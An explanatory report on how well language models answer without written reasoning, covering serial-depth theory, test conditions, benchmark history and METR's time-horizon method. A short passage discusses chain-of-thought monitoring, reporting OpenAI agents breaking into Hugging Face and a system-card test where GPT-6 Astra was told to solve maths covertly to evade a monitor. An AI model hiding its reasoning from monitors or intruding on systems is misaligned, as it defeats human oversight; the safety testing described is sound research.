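# How well AI models reason without writing out their reasoning, from GPT-3 to the frontier models of 2026

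## What counts as answering without a chain of thought?

A large language model answers a question by producing text one piece at a time. On hard problems it usually does better if it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT). Its no-CoT accuracy is the share of questions it gets right when it goes straight to the answer, with no written steps, visible or hidden. Its reasoning-enabled accuracy is the share it gets right when it may write steps first. Both have risen a great deal since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and the gap between them is relevant to how much of a model's reasoning a person can read. Comparing published scores over time requires care, because labels such as "non-reasoning" often cover models that did write steps.

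### Layers, passes and written steps

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be short words, fragments of longer ones, punctuation marks, or numbers of a few digits. To choose the next token, the model turns every token so far into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list, partly by mixing in information from the tokens before it. One trip through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The model adds that token to the text and runs another pass on the longer text. Nearly all current language models use this design, called a transformer.

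Each layer does a vast amount of work in parallel, but a single pass through the model limits how many steps can run in sequence, each depending on the one before. A result that first appears in layer 40 can be used in layer 41 and above, but it can't return to layer 1 within the same pass. The designers fix the number of layers in advance, so easy and hard questions go through the same number.

The calculation (23 × 4 + 19) ÷ 3 has three operations, and each one after the first needs the previous result. A model that can write out its reasoning produces 23 × 4 = 92, then 92 + 19 = 111, then 111 ÷ 3 = 37. By the time it gets to the addition, 92 is already a token in the text, so the next forward pass takes it in at the first layer and can use every layer to work with it. A model that must answer immediately has to produce 37 as its next token. Some layers have to compute 92 or something equivalent,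 later layers 111, and still later layers 37, all in a single forward pass. Real networks may not separate the steps this neatly, but they are still limited by their number of layers. A large model probably has more than enough layers for three dependent steps but may not have enough for thirty.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) measures that limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out before it produces something readable, such as a written token. To calculate it, the paper breaks the network down into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and counts the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. For a transformer with L layers, a text of T tokens and internal lists of D numbers, the depth is on the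 order of L × (log T + log D). The logarithms come from sums, which can be computed partly in parallel. Adding eight numbers takes three rounds rather than seven, because pairs can be added at the same time.

For the largest model in Google's open Gemma 3 family, with 27 billion parameters, they calculate an upper bound on depth of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T operations, or 11,662 when the text length T is at its maximum. Filling the whole input with text raises the bound by only 340 operations, about 3%. A longer prompt therefore gives the model more room for parallel work but hardly lengthens the chains of steps it can carry out. Each operation is also very small, so multiplying two two-digit numbers could take many of them. The bound doesn't show how much of the available depth a trained model uses.

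Theorists have reached similar conclusions for transformers in general. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, roughly the class of problems that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input grows. With an unlimited chain of thought, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that a single-layer transformer must write at least k tokens to follow a chain of k references through a text, unless it is very large.

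These statements describe what happens as inputs grow, so finding out whether a particular model can solve a particular problem in one pass takes measurement. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recounts an early measurement from 2021, in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of grade-school maths problems when trained to write out the steps and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. In the paper's own experiments, written steps helped only on benchmarks whose problems are thought to resist parallel shortcuts, as the depth argument predicts. Designers can loosen the depth limit with recurrent depth, where a model runs the same block of layers several times within one pass.

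How much a model can do without a chain of thought matters most to people who read chains of thought to oversee AI systems, because on those tasks they have only the model's actions to go by. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside researchers relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes one investigator as saying that a lack of transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a direct test of whether a model can evade such monitoring. OpenAI told Astra to solve maths problems in secret while it did a programming job, and chose problems that took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. Astra could solve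 some that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly always failed in this setting, but a monitor that had access to everything and was told to look for stray mathematics caught it every time. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to misbehaviour that needs no chain of thought. The system card also reports that Astra can do far more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could.

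### Three test conditions

In a strict immediate answer, the model produces the answer first, with no visible or hidden reasoning before it. Only this condition measures no-CoT accuracy. The measurement is clearest when the answer is a single token, such as 37. It is less clear when the answer is long, such as a computer program or a coded message, because each token starts a new pass and the model can work things out as it writes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, which tests Astra on 37 benchmarks, therefore separates the 31 with short answers from 6 "generation" benchmarks, which include competitive programming. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it notes that Astra's gains extend to tasks that require an immediate number, where the model cannot move its steps into the final output or tool calls.

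A "non-reasoning" mode is a looser condition, because the model can still write a chain of thought in its visible reply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, explains that reasoning models produce reasoning tokens in addition to ordinary input and output tokens. Developers set a parameter for reasoning effort, and some models accept the value "none". Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* states that GPT-5.1 defaults to "none" and that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models do not support it; OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* lists it for that later model too. The setting turns off the separate reasoning tokens but does not restrict the visible reply. Given the sum above, a model set to "none" can write all three lines in its reply, finish with 37 and register zero reasoning tokens. A tester who leaves GPT-5.1 on its default and asks only for a solution gets this condition, perhaps without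 noticing.

The third condition is a reasoning mode at low effort. OpenAI says the effort parameter guides how much the model thinks, so at "low" a model may write hidden steps for one question and none for the next. For some models, "low" is the lowest setting available. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists settings from "low" to "max", and OpenAI's *Model guidance* also rules out "none" for GPT-6.1 Sol, although GPT-6.1 Terra still has it. OpenAI has run Astra with reasoning off in its own tests, but the system card mentions no current plans to offer others that setting.

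Outside testers of Astra therefore have to set effort to "low" and enforce the strict condition themselves. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* did so with a system prompt that puts the model in "recall mode", and found no hidden reasoning tokens in any of 71,000 samples. A high setting doesn't guarantee a chain of thought either. In one of OpenAI's security tests, where Astra was told in the prompt that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, some successful attacks at the highest effort settings contained no chain-of-thought tokens. Testers therefore have to classify each answer by whether its transcript contains a chain of thought, whatever the effort setting.

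A trend line from GPT-3 to Astra needs the strict condition at both ends. The oldest models had no hidden reasoning to switch off, so for them the condition only means keeping steps out of the reply. The strict condition is also needed for comparisons across many kinds of task, with long-answer tasks grouped separately, for tests of how many facts a model can link, and for tests of filler tokens, which are text without content, such as a count from 1 to 300, that the tester puts between question and answer. To explain the jump in 2026, researchers would want to test Astra and its predecessors with the same method of enforcement. Measuring the gap to reasoned answers takes two scores for the same model on the same questions, one under the strict condition and one with reasoning enabled. The second score varies with reasoning effort, so the effort level should be stated. Scores from a non-reasoning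 or low-effort mode, without transcripts, are unsuitable for any of these comparisons. At best they give a rough upper limit on the strict score, because a model with room for a few steps will usually do at least as well as one with none.

### How testers enforce an immediate answer

The simplest method is to tell the model to give the final answer as its very first token, with no explanation or scratch work. Models trained in long reasoning do not always comply, so testers put ten or twenty example questions before the real one, each followed by only its answer, which makes the model likely to reply the same way. Some testers also begin the model's reply with "Answer:", so that the next token comes where the answer belongs.

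A cap on output length prevents long derivations. Twenty tokens are enough for a name or a number, but also for intermediate results such as "92, 111, 37". The tester therefore also needs a scoring rule that marks an answer wrong if anything comes before it except a stock opening like "the answer is". Finally, the tester checks the number of reasoning tokens that the interface reports for each response and rejects any response where it is above zero. This check depends on the company reporting the number accurately, which an outsider cannot verify.

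Researchers can test the whole setup by including problems that a model should not be able to solve in a single pass. If the model scores near chance on them, it is probably not using a hidden scratchpad. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, Astra solved 15% of KenKen puzzles (small arithmetic grids) and 31% of sudokus under the strict condition, which is consistent with it having no hidden scratchpad. But it also scored 98% or more on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and suitable control problems are getting harder to find.

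Google's Gemini 3 Pro is hard to test this way because users cannot switch its reasoning off. One evaluator tested it on multi-hop questions, where a model must find one fact to know which fact to look up next, such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" The evaluator reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, and combined nearly all the methods above, including twenty examples with bare answers, a reply already begun for the model, and a 20-token limit. The evaluator counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. With filler tokens, Gemini got 60% of two-step questions right, against 31% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. That gap is large, so it matters whether the method reliably prevented reasoning.

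The method could make the score too low or too high. The unusual prompt may lower it, and rejecting every response with reasoning can't raise it. But Gemini may also have reasoned on some questions without OpenRouter returning the reasoning. The evaluator put the chance that this inflated the results significantly at a bit less than 10%, partly because a much higher output limit made no substantial difference. A model that was reasoning out of view should have done better with more room.

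Gemini also scored at or near chance on questions with four steps. Claude Opus 4.5 answers more than 95% of these correctly when it is allowed to reason, so hidden reasoning should have been easiest to detect there. This seems to me the better argument, and it also counts against hidden reasoning on only some of the questions. If Gemini had reasoned on, say, a fifth of all questions, it should have got roughly a fifth of the four-step ones right.

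 The estimate does assume that Gemini was no more inclined to reason on short questions than on long ones.

The devices failed to stop Gemini from reasoning on one question, which asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini reasoned every time when the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was zero. The evaluator then raised the temperature to 0.3 and drew responses until eight had come back without reasoning. All eight answers were right.

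## How well did models answer immediately between GPT-3 and GPT-4?

Between 2020 and 2024, language models that had to answer immediately did well on short sums and on many questions of fact and common sense, but badly on problems that need several dependent steps. The newest models covered in this section came out in 2024, and current models do far better under the same condition. The older scores show where the trend started and which kinds of question kept no-CoT accuracy low.

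### GPT-3 and arithmetic

Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They tested it on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random instances of each, and counted only exact answers as correct. The prompt included solved examples that gave the answer without any working, such as "What is 48 plus 76?" followed by 124. Researchers call a prompt with examples few-shot and a prompt without them zero-shot.

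With examples, GPT-3 solved 100% of two-digit additions and 98.9% of two-digit subtractions. On three-digit numbers, it solved 80.2% of additions and 94.2% of subtractions. Its accuracy fell to 25–26% on four-digit problems and 9–10% on five-digit ones. It solved 29.2% of two-digit multiplications.

Carrying is one likely reason for the collapse. A model writes its answer from left to right, but carries run from right to left. In 4,876 + 5,127 = 10,003, the leading 1 depends on a carry that starts in the units column and passes through all the others. A model that must answer immediately has to work out all the carries before it writes the first digit. GPT-3's wrong answers often had a missing carry, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation but making mistakes along the way. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) explains that these models also split large numbers into tokens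 in unpredictable ways, so the digits of two long numbers may not line up. Some of the drop between three and five digits may therefore come from how the model takes in the numbers rather than from weak reasoning.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers by searching its training data for the three-digit test problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, far too few to explain the scores. But GPT-3 did depend on familiar numbers. *Language Model Behavior* notes that GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321, a pair that probably appears often in text, though it generally did poorly with large numbers. The paper also notes that models' accuracy at arithmetic correlates strongly with how often the numbers occur in text.

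GPT-3's result on the "one-digit composite" test bears most directly on reasoning. The model had to evaluate expressions such as 6 + (4 × 8), with three single digits and two operations, and got 21.3% right. It made no errors in 2,000 two-digit additions, so addition was not the obstacle. The new difficulty was that one operation needed the result of the other. A large network has enough layers for two dependent steps, so the failure suggests that GPT-3 had not been trained to use its layers this way.

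Accuracy depended heavily on model size. The next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time. Immediate-answer scores from this period also depended on the wording of the prompt. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists GPT-3's scores without examples as 76.9% on two-digit addition, 34.2% on three-digit addition, 4% on four-digit addition and 9.75% on the composite problems. Adding a few solved sums to the prompt, with no working shown, more than doubled its accuracy on three-digit addition.

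Simple sums are no longer a useful test. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 100% on both simple addition and simple subtraction. The other three models in the study scored at least 98.5%. None of the four had special training in arithmetic or the usual training in following instructions.

### The same questions with and without written steps

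In 2022, researchers began to measure systematically what written steps add. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of the same few-shot prompt. One gave each example question with only its answer, and the other added a short written solution before the answer. Nobody retrained the models, so the difference in scores measures the effect of writing steps. The models included Google's PaLM in three sizes and text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

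In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave the model no examples. To get a chain of thought, they began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" and took the answer from what came next. To get an immediate answer, they put a similar phrase straight after the question and took the first number or option letter that appeared, which is close to the strict condition.

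The third set of figures comes from *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which tested 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. In the immediate condition, the prompt told the model to give the answer at once, and the answer appeared, on average, within the first 60 characters of the output. That leaves room for a short calculation before the answer, so this condition is slightly looser than the strict one.

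The tests in the table differ mainly in how many steps they need:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, most of which take several steps.
- SingleOp and MultiArith are easier sets of word problems. SingleOp needs one operation and MultiArith needs more than one.
- MATH contains harder, competition-style mathematics.
- Shuffled Objects asks where three objects end up after a series of swaps.
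- BIG-Bench Hard, from Suzgun and colleagues, is a mixed set of mostly algorithmic, arithmetic and logical problems.
- CommonsenseQA asks everyday questions, and MMLU asks exam questions from many subjects.

Scores are percentages of correct answers, and differences are in percentage points. Only the rows from Wei and colleagues are for prompts with examples.

| Model | Test | Immediate | Chain of thought | Difference | Source |
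|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | GSM8K | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 | Wei and colleagues |
| PaLM 62B | GSM8K | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 | Wei and colleagues |
| PaLM 540B | GSM8K | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 | Wei and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 | Wei and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | SingleOp | 90.9 | 88.8 | −2.1 | Wei and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 33.8 | 91.7 | +57.9 | Wei and colleagues |
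| text-davinci-002 | CommonsenseQA | 79.5 | 73.5 | −6.0 | Wei and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 | +30.3 | Kojima and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 | +61.0 | Kojima and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | Shuffled Objects | 31.3 | 52.4 | +21.1 | Kojima and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 31.9 | 29.8 | −2.1 | Sprague and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 45.6 | 62.8 | +17.2 | Sprague and colleagues |
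| Llama 3.1 70B | BIG-Bench Hard | 54.8 | 78.9 | +24.1 | Sprague and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | BIG-Bench Hard | 64.5 | 84.6 | +20.1 | Sprague and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 18.5 | 85.4 | +66.9 | Sprague and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 58.8 | 95.8 | +37.0 | Sprague and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | MATH | 35.2 | 73.3 | +38.1 | Sprague and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | MMLU | 83.4 | 87.5 | +4.1 | Sprague and colleagues |
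| GPT-4o | CommonsenseQA | 87.3 | 86.5 | −0.8 | Sprague and colleagues |

In 2022, the best general models solved fewer than one in five GSM8K problems when they had to answer immediately. Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, had the highest immediate GSM8K score in the comparison by Wei and colleagues, at 19.7%, and reached 63.1% with written steps. Without steps, text-davinci-002 scored 31.3% on Shuffled Objects, about what it would get by guessing among three objects, so it was probably not tracking the swaps at all.

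The zero-shot baselines may understate the models' ability, because a model can fail by replying in the wrong form. Kojima and colleagues tried two wordings of the answer phrase. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% with one wording and 54.3% with the other. Guessing would give about 50%, so the lower score must come largely from replies that were neither yes nor no. On a coin-flip test with the same problem, written steps appear to add 79 points with the first wording and 34 with the second. Arithmetic scores changed much less. The second wording raised the GSM8K score only from 10.4% to 12.5%.

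### Why larger models gained more from writing steps

Increasing PaLM's size from 8 to 540 billion parameters raised its immediate score on GSM8K by 13 points, but its chain-of-thought score by almost 53. The GPT models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters all did slightly worse with a chain of thought than without one. Wei and colleagues describe the chains that small models wrote as fluent but illogical.

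A rough calculation helps to explain this. On SingleOp, where each problem takes one operation, the three PaLM models scored 41.8%, 87.9% and 94.1% with immediate answers. Suppose that a longer problem takes four such steps, and that a model writing them out gets each one right at its SingleOp rate, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole problem right is that rate to the fourth power:

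- PaLM 8B: 0.418⁴ ≈ 3%
- PaLM 62B: 0.879⁴ ≈ 60%
- PaLM 540B: 0.941⁴ ≈ 78%

The actual chain-of-thought scores on GSM8K were 4%, 30% and 57%. The two larger models scored below the estimates, as expected if GSM8K's steps are harder than SingleOp's, but the scores rose in a similar way. Once a model gets single steps mostly right, writing them down lets it combine them. To answer immediately, the model must also link the steps inside one forward pass, and that ability grew much more slowly.

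Wei and colleagues ran two checks that support this explanation, using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. LaMDA scored 6.5% on GSM8K when it answered immediately and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It scored 6.1% when the examples had the written solution after the answer, and 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps. The improvement therefore depended on writing the actual steps before the answer.

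On some tests, the gap between chain-of-thought and immediate scores narrowed in larger models. On MultiArith it was 12 points for PaLM 8B, 66 for PaLM 62B and 52 for PaLM 540B. Between the 62B and 540B models, the immediate score jumped from 7.3% to 42.2%, while the chain-of-thought score reached 94.7% and could hardly rise further. By 2024 the gap was also narrowing with scale on GSM8K, from 67 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 49 for Llama 3.1 70B, whose immediate score was twice as high. On the harder MATH problems the gap still widened, from 33 points for the 8B model to 42 for the 70B model.

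On any one test, the gap between immediate and reasoned answers tends to widen as models become able to use written steps, then narrow as scores with reasoning approach the maximum. A narrowing gap on an old benchmark may only mean that the benchmark is too easy for models that can write out their work. Finding out whether the gap is narrowing today requires harder tests.

### Which kinds of task needed the steps

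Sprague and colleagues reviewed 4,642 papers from three research conferences held in 2024 and found 110 papers, with 1,218 comparisons, that tested direct answers against chain-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to write out its reasoning. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as following an algorithm, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks, immediate answers were almost as accurate, averaging 56.1% compared with 56.8% with a chain of thought.

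Published comparisons could give a skewed picture, since people who write papers about chain of thought may pick tasks that suit it. The second part of the work avoids that problem, because the researchers ran 20 datasets on all 14 models themselves. Averaged over the models, the results were:

| Kind of task | Immediate | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2 | 56.1 |
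| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Reasoning about everyday text | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 |

Even the small gain on knowledge questions came mostly from those that involved mathematics, such as a business question that requires a calculation. The researchers sorted MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. Questions where one appeared in either accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain.

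They then tested whether written steps help more with working out what to calculate in a mathematical or logical problem or with carrying out the calculation. Models first wrote a plan, which for mathematics was a short computer program. The model then either answered immediately from its own plan or worked through the plan in text. In a third version, ordinary software ran the program. For many datasets and models, having the plan accounted for less than half of the gain from a chain of thought, and most of the gain came from working through the plan in text. The software did better still in most cases. The models of 2024 could thus often work out what to calculate but failed to carry out the calculation without written steps.

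An earlier result seems to conflict with this. When Wei and colleagues let LaMDA write only an equation before its answer, it scored 5.4% on GSM8K, no better than when it answered immediately. They concluded that turning a word problem into an equation was too hard for the model. Both findings may be right for their time. LaMDA could not reliably write the equation, but by 2024 better models could, which left calculation as the main obstacle. If so, immediate-answer scores on word problems measured both reading and calculation in 2022, but mostly calculation in 2024.

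GSM8K-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, offers some support for this view. GPT-4o's immediate score fell from 58.8% on the original to 26.0% on the harder version, although the stories were nearly the same. But the researchers included this set because models may have seen GSM8K problems in training, and changing the numbers makes memorised answers useless. The drop could therefore come from harder arithmetic or from the loss of memorised answers. GPT-4o's score with written steps also fell by a similar amount, from 95.8% to 60.3%.

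Models can score about the same with and without written steps because they don't need the steps or because they do badly either way. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4o got about 87% under both conditions, so it needed no written steps for most of the questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, all 14 models, weak and strong, scored between 18% and 29% under both conditions. That is close to guessing among four options, so these scores can't be used to judge the value of written steps. Multi-hop questions seem easy to answer immediately in this data, since a chain of thought gave no overall gain on a set called MuSiQue, but they need to be examined separately.

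A few of the immediate scores are probably too low for technical reasons. For instance, the scoring program could not find an answer in 12.8% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's immediate replies on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 0.3% of GPT-4o's, so Gemini's score of 50.3% likely understates its ability.

### Why later published scores do not continue the series

With GPT-3, a score labelled "zero-shot" or "few-shot" normally measured immediate answers, because the model rarely wrote out its reasoning unless the prompt led it to. Sprague and colleagues point out that developers now train chat models heavily to write chains of thought, and that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 do so by default on reasoning problems. Unless the prompt tells these models to answer at once, their maths scores therefore measure accuracy with written reasoning. Those scores may still be labelled "zero-shot" because the prompt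 contained no examples.

Most maths scores that companies published for models of the GPT-4 era therefore probably don't measure immediate answers. Comparing them with the GPT-3 scores makes the improvement look much larger than it was. On GSM8K, for example, text-davinci-002 scored 10.4% in 2022 when answering immediately with a zero-shot prompt, and GPT-4o scored 95.8% in 2024 with a chain of thought, which is about 85 points higher. GPT-4o scored 58.8% when answering immediately, so the like-for-like rise was about 48 points, and the other 37 came from letting GPT-4o write out its reasoning. Even the 48 points are approximate, because the two teams worded their prompts differently.

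The name "GPT-3" is also ambiguous, because the model in the 2020 arithmetic tests is different from the one in many 2022 comparisons. Kojima and colleagues list the original GPT-3 separately from text-davinci-002, which was further trained to follow instructions and used data from as late as June 2021. A trend line from the composite arithmetic problems of 2020 to the word problems of 2022 would connect results from different models on different tests.

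None of these three comparisons includes the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4o is the nearest model with both scores on the same questions. To place GPT-4 on the trend, researchers would have to test it while requiring immediate answers.

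## How can models six years apart be compared on one scale?

No single test can measure the progress of language models from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-3 would score near zero on problems hard enough to challenge Astra, and Astra would probably score near the maximum on problems that GPT-3 solved half the time. A benchmark is saturated once a model scores too close to the maximum for the test to measure further improvement. Between these extremes, equal gains in percentage points don't represent equal reductions in errors. A rise from 50% to 59% removes less than a fifth of a model's errors, while a rise from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of them.

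In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues argued that individual benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare models as far apart as OpenAI's GPT-2 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The team, mostly from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, proposed measuring a model's time horizon instead. This is how long it takes people to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

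### From test results to a time horizon

The method has five steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. Kwa and colleagues used 170, from picking out a shell script among four file names (3 seconds) to speeding up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips (8 hours).
2. Assign each task a human time. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does.
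3. Run the model on every task and record each success or failure. Each model had about eight attempts per task.
4. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. On this axis, the step from one minute to two is as wide as the step from one hour to two.
5. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR measured a time horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. METR lets the models reason and use tools, but the method also works for immediate answers if the tester enforces the strict condition in step 3. It then gives a no-CoT time horizon.

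A horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works. A model with a no-CoT horizon of ten minutes still starts its answer after a single forward pass. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so a model may reliably solve some and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

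### The formula, and why a flat curve is fragile

The curve gives the probability P of success on a task with human time t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · ln(t/h)))

Here h is the 50% horizon and a is the slope, which is negative. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is one half. The odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) are (t/h)^(−a), so each doubling of task length multiplies them by 2^(−a). At an 80% success rate, the odds of failure are one to four, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/(−a)).

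The test of Astra on 37 benchmarks produced two fits that show what the slope does. One used only the 31 real benchmarks with short answers. The other added ten invented benchmarks of very long tasks, on which the testers assumed that Astra would score zero. The published results list h and a without a formula, so applying this one to them is a reconstruction, but it reproduces the reported 80% horizons:

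- With h = 2.5 hours and a = −0.276, the 80% horizon is 150 minutes × 0.0066, or about 60 seconds.
- With h = 18.7 minutes and a = −0.554, it is 18.7 minutes × 0.082, or about 1.5 minutes.

METR (2026), in an analysis of its own modelling choices, publishes the same curve with a positive slope β in place of −a.

The fit with the much longer 50% horizon therefore has the shorter 80% horizon. The formula gives these success rates for the two curves:

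| Human time | h = 2.5 hours, a = −0.276 | h = 18.7 minutes, a = −0.554 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | 84% |
| 10 minutes | 68% | 59% |
| 1 hour | 56% | 34% |
| 10 hours | 41% | 13% |

The curves nearly agree on one-minute tasks, but their 50% horizons differ by a factor of eight. A flat curve crosses the 50% line at a shallow angle, so raising or lowering it slightly moves the crossing point a long way. If Astra scored 55% instead of 50% at its old horizon, with the slope unchanged, its horizon would double from 2.5 hours to about 5.2 hours on the flatter curve, but grow only by a factor of 1.4 on the steeper one.

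Flat curves can even make a better model look worse. METR took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, but almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the original curve. Without them, the best fit was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

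One remedy is to fit a single slope for all models. METR found that this predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a separate slope for each model. Another is to report no horizon when the curve is too flat. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which extended the method to nine existing benchmarks, left out results where doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Under that rule, Astra's flatter fit, with a factor of 1.21, would be left out. Its steeper fit, with a factor of 1.47, would be kept, but largely because of the invented zeros.

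### Guesses, weights and error bars

Multiple-choice tests need a correction for lucky guesses. A model that guesses among four options gets 25% right however hard the questions are. With two options it gets 50%, so the uncorrected curve might have no 50% horizon. If c is the score from guessing, the corrected accuracy is (raw accuracy − c) / (1 − c). A raw score of 62.5% on four-option questions becomes 50%. The scores of 18% to 29% that 14 models got on GPQA in 2024 become −9% to 5%, which is about zero.

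In its work on existing benchmarks, METR set c to 1/n for questions with n options and to zero for free answers. For AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it used 1/1000. The correction assumes that a model either solves a question or picks an answer at random. A model that rules out two of four options will average 50% on questions it can't solve, and the correction removes only part of that score.

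Testers also have to decide how much each benchmark counts. The short-answer benchmarks in the Astra test range from 36 to 5,250 questions. If every question counted equally, the largest benchmark would have almost 150 times the influence of the smallest. Giving each benchmark the same total weight prevents this, but then each question in a small benchmark has a large effect on the result. METR compromises by grouping similar tasks into families and dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the choice of weights determines whether the average estimates performance on a randomly drawn task, on a randomly drawn family or on something in between.

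Researchers usually compute error bars on a horizon with the bootstrap. They draw a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and fit the curve again. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. METR draws task families first, then tasks within them, then individual attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the method, cites a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval is much wider when the curve is flat. For Astra's fit to the real benchmarks, the upper end of the interval lies far beyond the longest tasks tested.

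The bootstrap accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling tasks and attempts. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or for the choice of curve. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

### Where the human times come from

Timing people on thousands of questions is expensive, so many human times are estimates. For the MATH benchmark, a METR researcher timed himself on 28 problems and used the results to estimate times for each difficulty level. He assumed that easy, medium and hard programming puzzles typically take 8, 20 and 40 minutes, based on his own practice for job interviews. Even in METR's main collection, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times.

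Testers can also ask a language model how long a person would need. Anthropic did this with Claude to estimate how much time Claude saves its users, and reports "promising accuracy" on software tasks with recorded times. That check doesn't cover logic puzzles or exam questions. When METR (2026) estimated time savings from transcripts of coding sessions, it put its judge's error at a factor of two to three. A model may also give a question a long time estimate because the question is hard for models. Success rates would then fall steadily as estimated time rose, even if they had no such relationship with real human times.

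Human estimates of task length are rough too. METR compared its researchers' estimates with recorded times and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. For single timed attempts, 80% fall within a factor of three. Errors this large widen the error bars and also bias the results. The longest listed times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. One statistical adjustment for this noise cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

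A model's time horizon also depends on which people were timed, even when the timing is careful. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real software issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

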